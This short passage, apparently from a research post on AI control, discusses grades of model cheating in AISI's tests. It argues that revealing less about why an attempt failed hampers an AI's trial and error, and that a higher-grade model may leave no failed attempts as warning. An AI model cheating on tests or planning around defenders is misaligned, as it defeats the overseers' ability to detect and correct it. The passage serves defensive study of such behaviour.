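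Defenders don't always need to know a threat's exact grade. Revealing less about why an attempt failed should hamper both trial and error and planning, so it is worth doing whether the cheating in AISI's tests was grade 3 or grade 4. The grade matters when a defender relies on failed attempts as a warning, because a grade 4 model may not produce any.
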